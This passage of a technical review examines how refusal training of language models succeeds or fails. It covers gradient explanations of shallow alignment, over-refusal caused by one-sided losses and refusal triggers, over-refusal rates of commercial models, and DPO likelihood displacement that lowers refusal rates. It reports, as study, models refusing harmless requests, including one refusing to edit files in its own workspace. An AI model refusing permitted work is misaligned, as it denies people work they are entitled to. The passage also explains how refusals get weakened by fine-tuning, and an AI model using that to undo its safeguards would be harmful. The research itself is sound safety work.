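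Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients. At each position, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is the probability the model gives that token, minus 1 if it is the reference token. If the reference token already has a probability of 0.99, no derivative is larger than 0.01 in size. If it has a probability of 0.01, its own derivative has size 0.99. Once a response has started as a refusal, the base model can predict much of the rest, so the later tokens contribute little to the gradient. Lyu and colleagues call this tendency to continue a response as it began autoregressive consistency. On 256 harmful instructions, they found that two base models gave the next token a much higher probability after the first few positions, both in refusals and in harmful answers.

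Lyu and colleagues prove that SFT and DPO leave later positions almost unchanged if the base model predicts the tokens there with probability close to 1. Real probabilities are lower, and they themselves regard about 0.5 as high for open-ended text. At 0.5, the reference token's derivative is still half its maximum size, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. A weaker version of the argument can still hold, because the derivative for a token, averaged over many refusals, is the model's probability minus the token's frequency in the data, which is zero wherever the two match. The theorem also requires smaller steps for longer training runs, which limits the total change in the parameters, so it doesn't rule out deeper changes from long training with larger steps.

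In the incomplete-learning account of Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*), the training signal itself weakens along the response. Early tokens have shorter chains of dependency and influence every later prediction, so they should receive stronger gradients, leaving later positions undertrained. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size by position but report no values for it. They report that the divergence between a chat model and its base model fell from about 1.8 at the start to 0.5 later, but every account predicts such a fall.

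One proposed sign of unfinished learning is the presence of base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. But probabilities sum to 1, so if the two models' distributions differ at all, the base model must favour some tokens. The most frequent examples were punctuation and formatting. In harmful contexts, there were also more base-favoured tokens at the start of a response (45) than later (35), although learning is most complete at the start according to the account.

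Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives a third explanation from the policy-gradient identity. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished response given its first t tokens. Position t contributes to the gradient of expected harm the covariance between h_t and ∇log π_θ(y_t | y_{<t}), averaged over the possible preceding tokens y_{<t}. The first token may determine whether the expected harm is 0.01 or 0.95. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, almost every possible next token leaves the expected harm at 0.95, so the covariance is close to zero. If the first k tokens completely determine the harm, later positions contribute nothing to the gradient.

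Bach and colleagues disagree with Young about whether more training of the same kind would help. Bach and colleagues think safety training has started a change that more of it could finish. According to a theorem of Young's, alignment stays shallow even when training perfectly minimises expected harm with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The theorem covers the objective used in RLHF, not SFT on reference refusals, and Young offers no experiments to support it.

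Recovery training provides some evidence against the idea that late positions inherently receive weak gradients. It uses ordinary cross-entropy at positions up to 100 tokens into a response, and 256 examples were enough to change the model's behaviour there. This result better fits the explanations of Qi and Lyu and their colleagues, because a refusal after harmful text is absent from normal data and hard for the base model to predict. It doesn't contradict Young, since adding the examples changes the objective.

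Bach and colleagues' own remedy also works. It penalises tokens that the base model favours in harmful contexts, while training the model to match an exaggerated version of the chat model's distribution. They report that harmful responses after a harmful opening fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. But this method also trains on harmful contexts, so its success does not show that signal decay was the cause.

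### Matching a safe model's distribution

Cross-entropy on a reference refusal gives the model one correct token per position. A safe model's full distribution also gives the probability of every other token. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) use the original chat model's full distribution to protect refusals while a customer fine-tunes the model. On harmful prompts, they minimise the KL divergence from that distribution to the distribution of the model in training.

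When 5% to 25% of the customer's data was harmful, the tuned model gave harmful responses 4.0% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% when the developer mixed refusal examples into the data. Yi and colleagues also removed the part of each customer update that conflicted with the safety gradient, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching distributions.

KL divergence counts every difference in probability, whether or not it affects safety. Suppose the safe model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.001 and the tuned model does so with probability 0.02. This twentyfold increase adds only about 0.016 to the divergence. If the safe model gives "cannot" and "can't" probabilities of 0.5 each and the tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.22, nearly fourteen times as much. *EOPSA* (2026) trained a student model to match a safer teacher and found a similar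 problem. Safety-critical tokens accounted for 48.3% of the divergence, and the rest came from function words and other differences unrelated to safety.

*SafeSteer* (2026) therefore restricts the loss to a small set of safety tokens. This removes much of the irrelevant variation but makes the result depend on which tokens are chosen. Neither version corrects faults in the model being copied, so if that model continues harmful text once it has begun, a model that matches it perfectly will too.

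### Explanations instead of stock phrases

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (*When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, 2026) keep the cross-entropy loss but change the text that the model has to predict. They found that half of Llama-3-8B's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary instructions began only about 1% of responses. They suspected that a model learns a stock refusal as a string with little connection to what the prompt means.

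To test this, they measured the gradient that different targets produced on the same four harmful prompts. The gradient's size was 58.6 for a fixed refusal and 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, but only 7.3 for varied responses that explained the harm in each request. A fixed explanation fell in between, at 26.2. The measurement covers only the model's output layer and can't separate the effects of length, relevance to the prompt and familiar wording.

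Across three combinations of model and dataset, training on the explanatory refusals left 11% to 35% of test responses harmful, compared with 24% to 49% for hard refusals. After continued fine-tuning, most responses were harmful in both groups, but the share was still lower for explanatory refusals (59% to 70%) than for hard refusals (75% to 87%).

Lyu and colleagues argue from gradients that training on predictable words changes the model little, while Zhang and colleagues find that more predictable refusals survive later training better. Both can be true despite the apparent tension, because a target that requires only a small change to the model may also leave less for later training to undo, without affecting what the model does after a harmful opening.

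Zhang and colleagues propose the perplexity of the training targets under the original model, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, as a proxy for how well refusals will last. The proxy is imperfect. For Qwen2.5-7B, another set of targets had a lower perplexity than the explanatory refusals (2.37 against 2.52) but led to more harmful responses after continued fine-tuning (64% against 59%). The loss still measures how well the model predicts a reference text, and it has no term that detects dangerous detail in an explanation the model writes for a new prompt.

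### Measuring refusal through selected tokens

A more direct approach is to measure the probability of words that usually signal a refusal. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, needed a differentiable measure of this kind to repair steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction that developers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour without retraining, and it can weaken refusals as a side effect. For a small set R of tokens such as "I" and "cannot", they define

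$$D_R = \sum_{v \in R} p_v\,(\log p_v - \log q_v),$$

where p_v is the probability that the unsteered model gives to token v, and q_v is the steered model's. These are the terms of the KL divergence that belong to refusal tokens. The sum becomes negative when the steered model gives those tokens more probability, so minimising it can strengthen refusal beyond its original level. A separate constraint limits refusals of harmless prompts.

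Li and Kasneci used the measure to find and remove the harmful component of each steering vector. In tests designed to get around refusals, steering had raised the average rate of unsafe responses in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 24.5% to 35.0%, and removing these components lowered it to 15.7%. They scored the responses with a grader rather than the token measure. The results do not show how well the measure would work as a loss for training refusals from scratch.

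The measure covers only the first four tokens of the unsteered model's own response, so it doesn't measure harmful text later on, and it misses refusals in unexpected words. The token "I" can also begin a helpful answer.

Young proposes measuring the probability of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", at several positions after harmful text. The associated training objective penalizes failure to recover with strength β, which adds β to the log-odds of a recovery token. If the base model would recover with probability 0.1%, a β of 5 raises this to about 13%, and reaching 90% takes a β of about 9.1. These figures assume that training can set each distribution freely. A recovery token also doesn't guarantee that the text after it is safe.

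*A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) adds a special warning token to the vocabulary instead of relying on ordinary words. It trains the model to produce this token at varying positions inside harmful answers, while a KL term limits other changes. Like the recovery training loss, this loss depends on what the model does after harmful text has begun. But it measures detection, so harmful text before the warning still violates the criterion unless the surrounding software withholds it.

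## Refusal training that also refuses harmless requests

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to respond to 1,000 different instructions with the same sentence, "I can't fulfill that request." By the end of the first epoch (one pass through the data), the training loss had fallen to 0.019. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the model's attack success rate (the share of responses without a refusal phrase) was zero. But the model also refused all 200 harmless instructions in a separate test, and all 720 responses repeated the training sentence exactly.

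The experiment was a control in a study of how harmless data can weaken refusals. The 1,000 instructions were also harmless, but Wang and colleagues had reworded them to make the original model more likely to refuse. They changed only the target responses between runs. In a second refusal run, the target for each instruction was the original model's own refusal if it had produced a distinct one, and the fixed sentence otherwise.

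| Target responses | Training loss | Harmful requests not refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1% | 3.0% |
| Helpful answers | 1.155 | 94% | 3.5% |
| One fixed refusal | 0.019 | 0% | 100% |
| 154 different refusals | 0.125 | 0% | 66.5% |

Wang and colleagues had predicted that refusal targets would preserve safety, and the zeros fit that prediction. They still call the control unresolved, because a model that refuses everything passes any test with only harmful prompts. The helpful answers were also far more varied than the refusals, so we can't separate the effects of refusing and repetition from this table.

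### The missing half of the criterion

A model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines an error rate for each requirement. The harmful compliance rate is the probability that a model produces unsafe content in response to a harmful prompt, and the over-refusal rate is the probability that it refuses a harmless one.

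Suppose a developer trains only on harmful prompts, drawn from a distribution H, with a fixed refusal r as the target. The loss is

$$L_H(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim H}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x)\big].$$

The loss can't be negative, and it is zero when the model gives r with probability 1 on every harmful prompt. A model that gives r on every prompt has zero loss, and so does a model that gives r only on harmful prompts, because the loss leaves out harmless prompts. More varied refusals don't remove the problem. Even if each refusal explains the harm in its own prompt, so that the model has to read the prompt to predict the refusal, the loss still doesn't depend on how the model responds to harmless prompts.

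A yes-or-no loss on the same prompts would have the same defect, since a model that refuses everything makes no errors on them. The defect therefore comes from omitting harmless prompts, not from the surrogate's smoothness. The consistency theorems don't rule it out, because they bound errors only on the distribution for which the developer computes the loss.

Since both models minimise the loss, the outcome depends on how far a refusal learned on one prompt spreads to others.

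### Similar gradients

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread through gradients. Let z(x) be the model's logits for the first token of its response to prompt x, and let g(x) be the gradient of the loss with respect to those logits. A training step on x with learning rate η changes the logits for another prompt x′ by approximately

$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\, K(x',x)\, g(x), \qquad K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\, \nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}.$$

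If the probability of refusal depends on the model's parameters in much the same way for two prompts, a training step that makes refusal more likely for one will usually make it more likely for the other.

K has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so Lu and colleagues approximated it and reduced it to one number: its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the norm of K(x′, x′). They averaged this measure over groups of 25 prompts. One group of toxic prompts and one of seemingly toxic prompts, which look dangerous but are harmless, came from XSTest, a benchmark of hand-written prompts. A typical seemingly toxic prompt asks how to kill a Python process. A third group, of ordinary prompts, came from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The similarity between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high and stayed roughly constant throughout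 safety training, so the training did little to separate them.

The refusal rates for the two kinds of prompt also rose together. Lu and colleagues trained three models on 21,000 examples, of which only 1,000 were refusals, yet all three came to refuse more than 20% of seemingly toxic prompts. The smallest model's probability of refusing an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% partway through training.

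The norm has no sign, so a high value means that training on one prompt can strongly affect another, but doesn't show whether refusal becomes more or less likely. The evidence for the direction of the effect comes from the refusal rates. The measure also reflects more than apparent danger, since seemingly toxic prompts were more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another.

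The proposed remedy adds a contrastive stage before safety training, using 250 seemingly toxic prompts from XSTest and 500 truly toxic ones from another dataset. Its loss pulls middle-layer activations from the same group together and pushes those from different groups apart, and it gives the most weight to pairs that are hardest to separate. The layers above stay frozen. Lu and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, the similarity of the activations sets an upper limit on the norm of K. They measured the similarity again after this stage and found that it had dropped substantially, though lowering the upper limit doesn't guarantee a lower norm.

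They then compared three versions of each model. The first had ordinary safety training, the second had the seemingly toxic XSTest prompts added to the same data, and the third had the contrastive stage first. The table shows the share of 1,319 harmless prompts that each version answered, with the share of safe responses to harmful prompts in brackets. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, a machine-generated benchmark that none of the versions had trained on.

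| Model | Ordinary training | XSTest prompts added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% (72%) | 69% (77%) | 83% (81%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% (95%) | 53% (95%) | 71% (94%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% (93%) | 59% (91%) | 85% (91%) |

The contrastive stage greatly reduced over-refusal with little or no loss of safety, but it also somewhat reduced general ability. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a grader preferred its responses to those of the ordinary version only 46% of the time.

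### Refusal triggers

Another explanation is that harmful requests usually contain harmless parts, such as "can you help me" or "create a video", and training pairs these with refusals too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these harmless parts refusal triggers. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for the steps to open it and retrieve them legally. They also wrote three more versions of each prompt, progressively less like the original.

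They tested these harmless prompts on an "uncensored" Llama-3-8B, which had refused only 3.6% of them before safety training. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused all the harmless ones, which the one-sided loss permits. It also refused 96% of the least similar versions, so this result doesn't show that particular phrases caused the refusals. A run in which harmless data carried 80% of the weight in the loss gives better evidence. In that run, the model refused 71% of the original triggers and 45% of the least similar versions.

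The two accounts are compatible, but they concern different prompts and lead to different remedies. XSTest prompts typically contain a dangerous-looking word used in a safe sense, whereas a trigger needn't look dangerous. Lu and colleagues trace the similarity to pretraining and change the model's activations before safety training, while Xue and colleagues change the harmless data.

### Whether harmless examples solve the problem

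Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data removes the defect in the one-sided loss, because a model that refuses everything no longer minimises it. But it may do little for harmless prompts that the model confuses with harmful ones.

Suppose a model cannot distinguish 250 harmless look-alikes from 1,000 harmful prompts, and so refuses all of them with the same probability p. Counting only the choice between refusing and answering, the loss on this group is

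$$-1000 \log p - 250 \log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = 0.8. Adding 20,000 recipe requests that the model easily tells apart doesn't change this. Adding more look-alikes lowers p, but it lowers it for the harmful prompts too. If the model always takes the likelier option, it refuses the whole group until the look-alikes outnumber the harmful prompts. Both sides improve only if the model learns to tell them apart.

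The experiments are largely consistent with this. Lu and colleagues already included 20,000 Alpaca examples in their ordinary training. Adding harmless prompts from XSTest helped one model on OR-Bench, left another unchanged and made the third slightly worse. Even on XSTest itself, the models trained on these additions answered only 74% to 84% of the harmless prompts. However, the addition was small, because XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts.

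Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with only 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers. These are their results for the uncensored Llama-3-8B:

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With trigger-based data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
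| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The choice of harmless data mattered more than the amount. But even with the better data, the model still refused most of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and it complied with more harmful requests. Triggers also don't easily explain the refusal of 96% of school mathematics problems, which have little in common with requests for help with crimes. Reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward had the same problem. Models trained this way refused 98% of the hard OR-Bench prompts with Alpaca and 57% with the trigger-based data.

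Training on harmless examples can also make a model less safe if it includes no refusals. When Wang and colleagues paired their 1,000 reworded instructions with helpful answers, the model stopped refusing 94% of the AdvBench requests, although it had seen no harmful data. The average harmfulness of its responses rose from 1.01 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, so many were still not fully harmful. A developer who corrects over-refusal with such examples therefore has to keep training the model to refuse harmful prompts, and measure both how often it refuses harmless requests and how often it answers harmful ones.

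### Over-refusal in current models

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured refusals in six commercial models in August 2026. A response counted as a refusal only if two graders from other developers agreed that it was one. XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject contain harmless prompts, and StrongREJECT contains harmful ones.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT |
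|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

We can no longer learn much about these models from XSTest, but we can from the newer benchmarks. Some of the newer prompts may be mislabeled, which would inflate the over-refusal rates. Even so, the differences between models show that over-refusal isn't just a side effect of safety. Haiku 4.5 refused 26 percentage points more of the harmless OR-Bench prompts than Gemini 3 Flash did, but only 3 points more of the harmful ones.

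Al Hasan and Biswas reached a similar conclusion from 21 open-weight models, many of them older. The correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03, although with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 11.7% of toxic ones, while both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Lu and colleagues observed that refusals of harmful and harmless prompts can rise together during the training of a single model, but the two rates need not move together across models that developers trained on different data.

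Jordan also compared the graders' verdicts with a search for refusal phrases at the start of each response. The search gave GPT-5 mini an overall refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with the graders' 20.9%, because the model often begins with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the graders 11.5%. Lu et al., Xue et al. and Wang et al. all used phrase matching to measure over-refusal, so the large differences they report are more reliable than their exact rates.

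Over-refusal can also be concentrated in one field. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tried twelve harmless biology research prompts five times each, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. *1GC-7RC* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 occasionally refused to edit files in its own workspace during coding work because it took them for suspicious third-party code. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless requests.

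Some developers now report both error rates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, those figures rose to 99.53% and 0.34%. Anthropic ran these tests without the separate classifiers that screen requests in production, so users may have benign requests refused more often than in the tests. When Jordan tested Opus 5, such a classifier blocked 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

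## Preference training that lowers the refusal rate

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) on harmful prompts alone can lower a model's refusal rate, even when it trains the model to prefer refusals. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on harmful prompts, and its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training loss still went down, because it depends on the difference between two responses' log-probabilities, not on how high either one is. Supervised training on refusals alone, by contrast, can produce a model that refuses everything.

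### The DPO loss, term by term

For a harmful prompt x, let y⁺ be the preferred response and y⁻ the other one. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is the frozen reference copy from which it starts. The loss on this pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a-b)\big), \qquad a = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}, \qquad b = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

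Here a is the change in the preferred response's log-probability since training began, and b is the same change for the other response. The difference a − b is the growth in the margin between the two log-probabilities. The constant β, often 0.1, scales this growth, and σ turns the result into a predicted probability that an annotator prefers y⁺. The negative logarithm of that probability is the cross-entropy of the prediction.

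Suppose β is 0.1, y⁺ is a refusal with a log-probability of −5, and y⁻ is a harmful answer at −6. Before training, the changes in these log-probabilities, a and b, are both zero, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Training then lowers the refusal's log-probability to −20 and the harmful answer's to −40. Now a is −15 and b is −34, so the margin a − b is 19 and the loss is −log σ(1.9), or 0.139. The loss has fallen by four fifths, but the refusal is about three million (e¹⁵) times less likely. The loss would be the same if the refusal's log-probability had risen to −3 and the harmful answer's had fallen to −23.

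These two responses held less than 1% of the probability at the start, and nearly all of that has moved to other responses. The loss has no term for where it went, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to this failure to account for responses outside the data. If the probability moves to differently worded refusals, the refusal rate doesn't fall.

Razin and colleagues named the phenomenon likelihood displacement, which they define as training that lowers the loss but also the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The consistency theorems for DPO don't rule out either kind, since they concern the ranking of pairs.

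### Why the preferred response can fall

A training step moves the parameters in the direction g⁺ − g⁻, where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of y⁺ and y⁻. Because both responses depend on the same parameters, the change in each log-probability depends on both gradients. To first order, the log-probability of y⁺ changes in proportion to ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻, and that of y⁻ in proportion to g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖². The margin therefore changes in proportion to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative, but both responses become less likely if g⁺·g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that Yuan and colleagues call this coupling between the responses gradient entanglement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both log-probabilities falling in a small model, Pythia-410M, during training on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and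 harmless responses.

Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on having many training examples or tokens, or on the SFT that usually comes first. Razin and colleagues tested a case with almost none of these complications. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with one preferred token and one dispreferred token. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

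| Model | Preferred token, other token | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yeah, yes, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |

The largest drop in probability in the table was harmless, because the probability moved to other spellings of the same word. The shift was harmful when the two training tokens were close in meaning. For example, a model trained to say "No" rather than "Never" became more likely to say "Yes". The results were similar without the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage and with a different preference loss.

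This happens because of how a language model computes its next token. The model condenses the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding, and has a fixed-length vector W for each token in its vocabulary, the unembedding. A token's logit is the dot product of the two. The DPO gradient moves h in the direction W(No) − W(Never), so every other token's logit rises or falls depending on how well its vector aligns with that direction. The subtraction cancels whatever the vectors for No and Never have in common.

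Suppose the token vectors differ only along one axis that runs from disagreement to agreement, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at 1. The direction from Never to No then points towards agreement. The model starts with 90% on No, 6% on Yes and 4% on Never, and training moves the hidden state h two units in that direction while the token vectors stay fixed. Never falls to 0.1%, No falls to 22%, and Yes rises to 78%. The odds of No over Never have grown sevenfold, so the DPO loss has fallen.

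In real training, the token vectors also change. Razin and colleagues cover this in their theorems, but they treat every hidden embedding as a freely adjustable parameter and assume very small training steps.

### Pairs made of two refusals

For their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues took harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and had each of two models write two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The preferred response was the refusal if there was only one, and otherwise the one that a general reward model scored higher. Because the models already refused most of the prompts, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

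DPO more than halved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts and lowered Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Nothing in the data or the loss rewarded helpfulness on other prompts, so the trade-off between refusals and helpfulness that is common in safety training does not explain these drops. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results.

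When both responses in a preference pair are refusals, both meet the target criterion, so a yes-or-no loss would have nothing to correct. DPO still widens the margin between them. If it does so by making both less likely, probability can shift to compliant responses, just as it shifted from "No" to "Yes".

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the other response. Then

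$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

This score has the same form as g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖², which is positive when training lowers the probability of the preferred response, but it uses summed embeddings in place of gradients. The exact expression also has a coefficient between −2 and 2 for every pair of positions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to 1. A developer can compute the score before training, with one pass of the model over the data.

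On subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a higher CHES score predicted greater displacement, meaning a larger fall in the preferred responses' log-probability, for every model tested. Training on pairs with low scores made the preferred responses more likely. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls, although earlier work had suspected it would.

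Filtering used a length-normalised version of the score, because the plain score tends to be high when the dispreferred response is longer. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals mostly scored higher than mixed pairs. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response also raised the refusal rate, but by less. DPO on human-labelled pairs written by a varied set of models caused no displacement.

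Filtering discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but when more were kept, the refusal rate fell again. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, refusal rates dropped as they had on the full data. Dropping every pair in which the judge gives both responses the same label may therefore provide much of the benefit without any embeddings.

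DPO can reduce safety because of the preference labels, as well as through displacement. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found that DPO on Dolci, an open preference dataset, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's safety score. They compared the concepts that the model's internal features detect in preferred and rejected responses, and found pairs in which the preferred response complies with an unsafe request. Differences measured in the data before training closely predicted the changes in the model's behaviour (R² = 0.9). Here the model learned compliance from the labels, so a better surrogate would not have helped.

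### When the reference model blocks a correction

Even if training raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer, the harmful answer may remain more likely. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. Unlike the contextual preference accuracy that Wills and colleagues use, this measure ignores the reference model. Open chat models scored below 60% on most common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, Llama-2-7B-Chat ranked 53% of pairs correctly after adjusting for length, whereas perfect optimisation would typically have given about 97%.

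The cause is visible once the loss is split into a part for the model and a part for the reference:

$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)} + \beta c\Big), \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}.$$

The model ranks the pair correctly when the first logarithm is at least zero, which happens exactly when the loss is at most −log σ(βc). Suppose the reference model gives the refusal one hundredth of the probability of the harmful answer, so c is 4.6. The loss then has to fall from 0.693 to 0.01 before the ranking flips if β is 1, but only to 0.49 if β is 0.1.

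If annotators disagree, the loss may never get that low. Let a share α of them prefer the refusal. As with any logistic loss, the minimum lies where the model's predicted log-odds, β(a − b), equal the annotators' log-odds. Write ρ_ref for the refusal's probability divided by the harmful answer's under the reference model, and ρ* for the same ratio after perfect training. Chen and colleagues' formula for the optimum is then

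$$\rho^* = \rho_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If 75% of annotators prefer the refusal, the odds in its favour are 3 to 1. Suppose the reference model's ratio of refusal probability to harmful-answer probability is 0.01. With β at 1, perfect training raises that ratio only to 0.03, so the harmful answer is still about 33 times as likely as the refusal. With β at 0.1, the ratio rises to 0.01 × 3¹⁰, or about 590, and the refusal becomes the more likely answer. The ranking changes at a β of about 0.24.

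A small β may not be enough for long responses, because their log-probabilities can differ by far more. If the refusal's log-probability starts 30 units below the harmful answer's, even a β of 0.1 makes the refusal the more likely response at the optimum only if more than 95% of annotators prefer it.

In practice, preference training tends to stop well short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues trained three models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the run they describe in most detail, with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the held-out loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's own responses rose together early in training, but later accuracy kept rising while quality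 declined. Chen and colleagues did not measure refusals in these experiments.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe a failure of this kind in refusal training. They ran DPO on an earlier version of their 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model, pairing good refusals with harmful answers the model had given. By the end, training accuracy was close to 100% and the average of β(a − b) was 1.03, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.3. However, the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts.

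Displacement can't explain this result, because the refusals became roughly 5,000 times more likely (the average of βa was +0.85, with β at 0.1). They were probably so unlikely at the start that even this gain made no practical difference. Menezes and colleagues conclude that success on two fixed texts doesn't show which first token a model will choose on its own. A later version refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts after SFT on refusals mixed with helpful answers. It used a different starting model and different data, so the two results aren't a controlled comparison of SFT with DPO.

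In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the formula for the optimum to derive a condition on each pair: the reference model's log-ratio of preferred to dispreferred response must exceed −Δr/β, where Δr is the true difference in reward. If it doesn't, DPO can end up in what they call the undesirable solution space, where the model favours the preferred response more than the reference did but still less than the dispreferred one. They also note that the gradient weakens as the model approaches the correct ranking. The effect is mild for a reference ratio of 0.01 and a β of 0.1, where the gradient's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.39, but severe when the log-ratio starts at −50, where the weight falls to 0.007.

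They conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the condition holds, which seems too strong. The algebra that converts the RLHF objective into the DPO loss works whichever response the optimum favours, and Chen and colleagues' formula gives the optimum of both methods. When the condition fails, RLHF's optimum also ranks the pair wrongly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The condition does identify the pairs that neither method would correct even with perfect training.

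### Repairs tested on refusals

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, start from the size of DPO's push on the refusal, which is proportional to σ(−β(a − b)). In the worked example, this weight falls from 0.5 to 0.13 even though the refusal has become three million times rarer, because the harmful answer has fallen further still. Their method, DOOR, replaces the difference with a sum of two separate losses:

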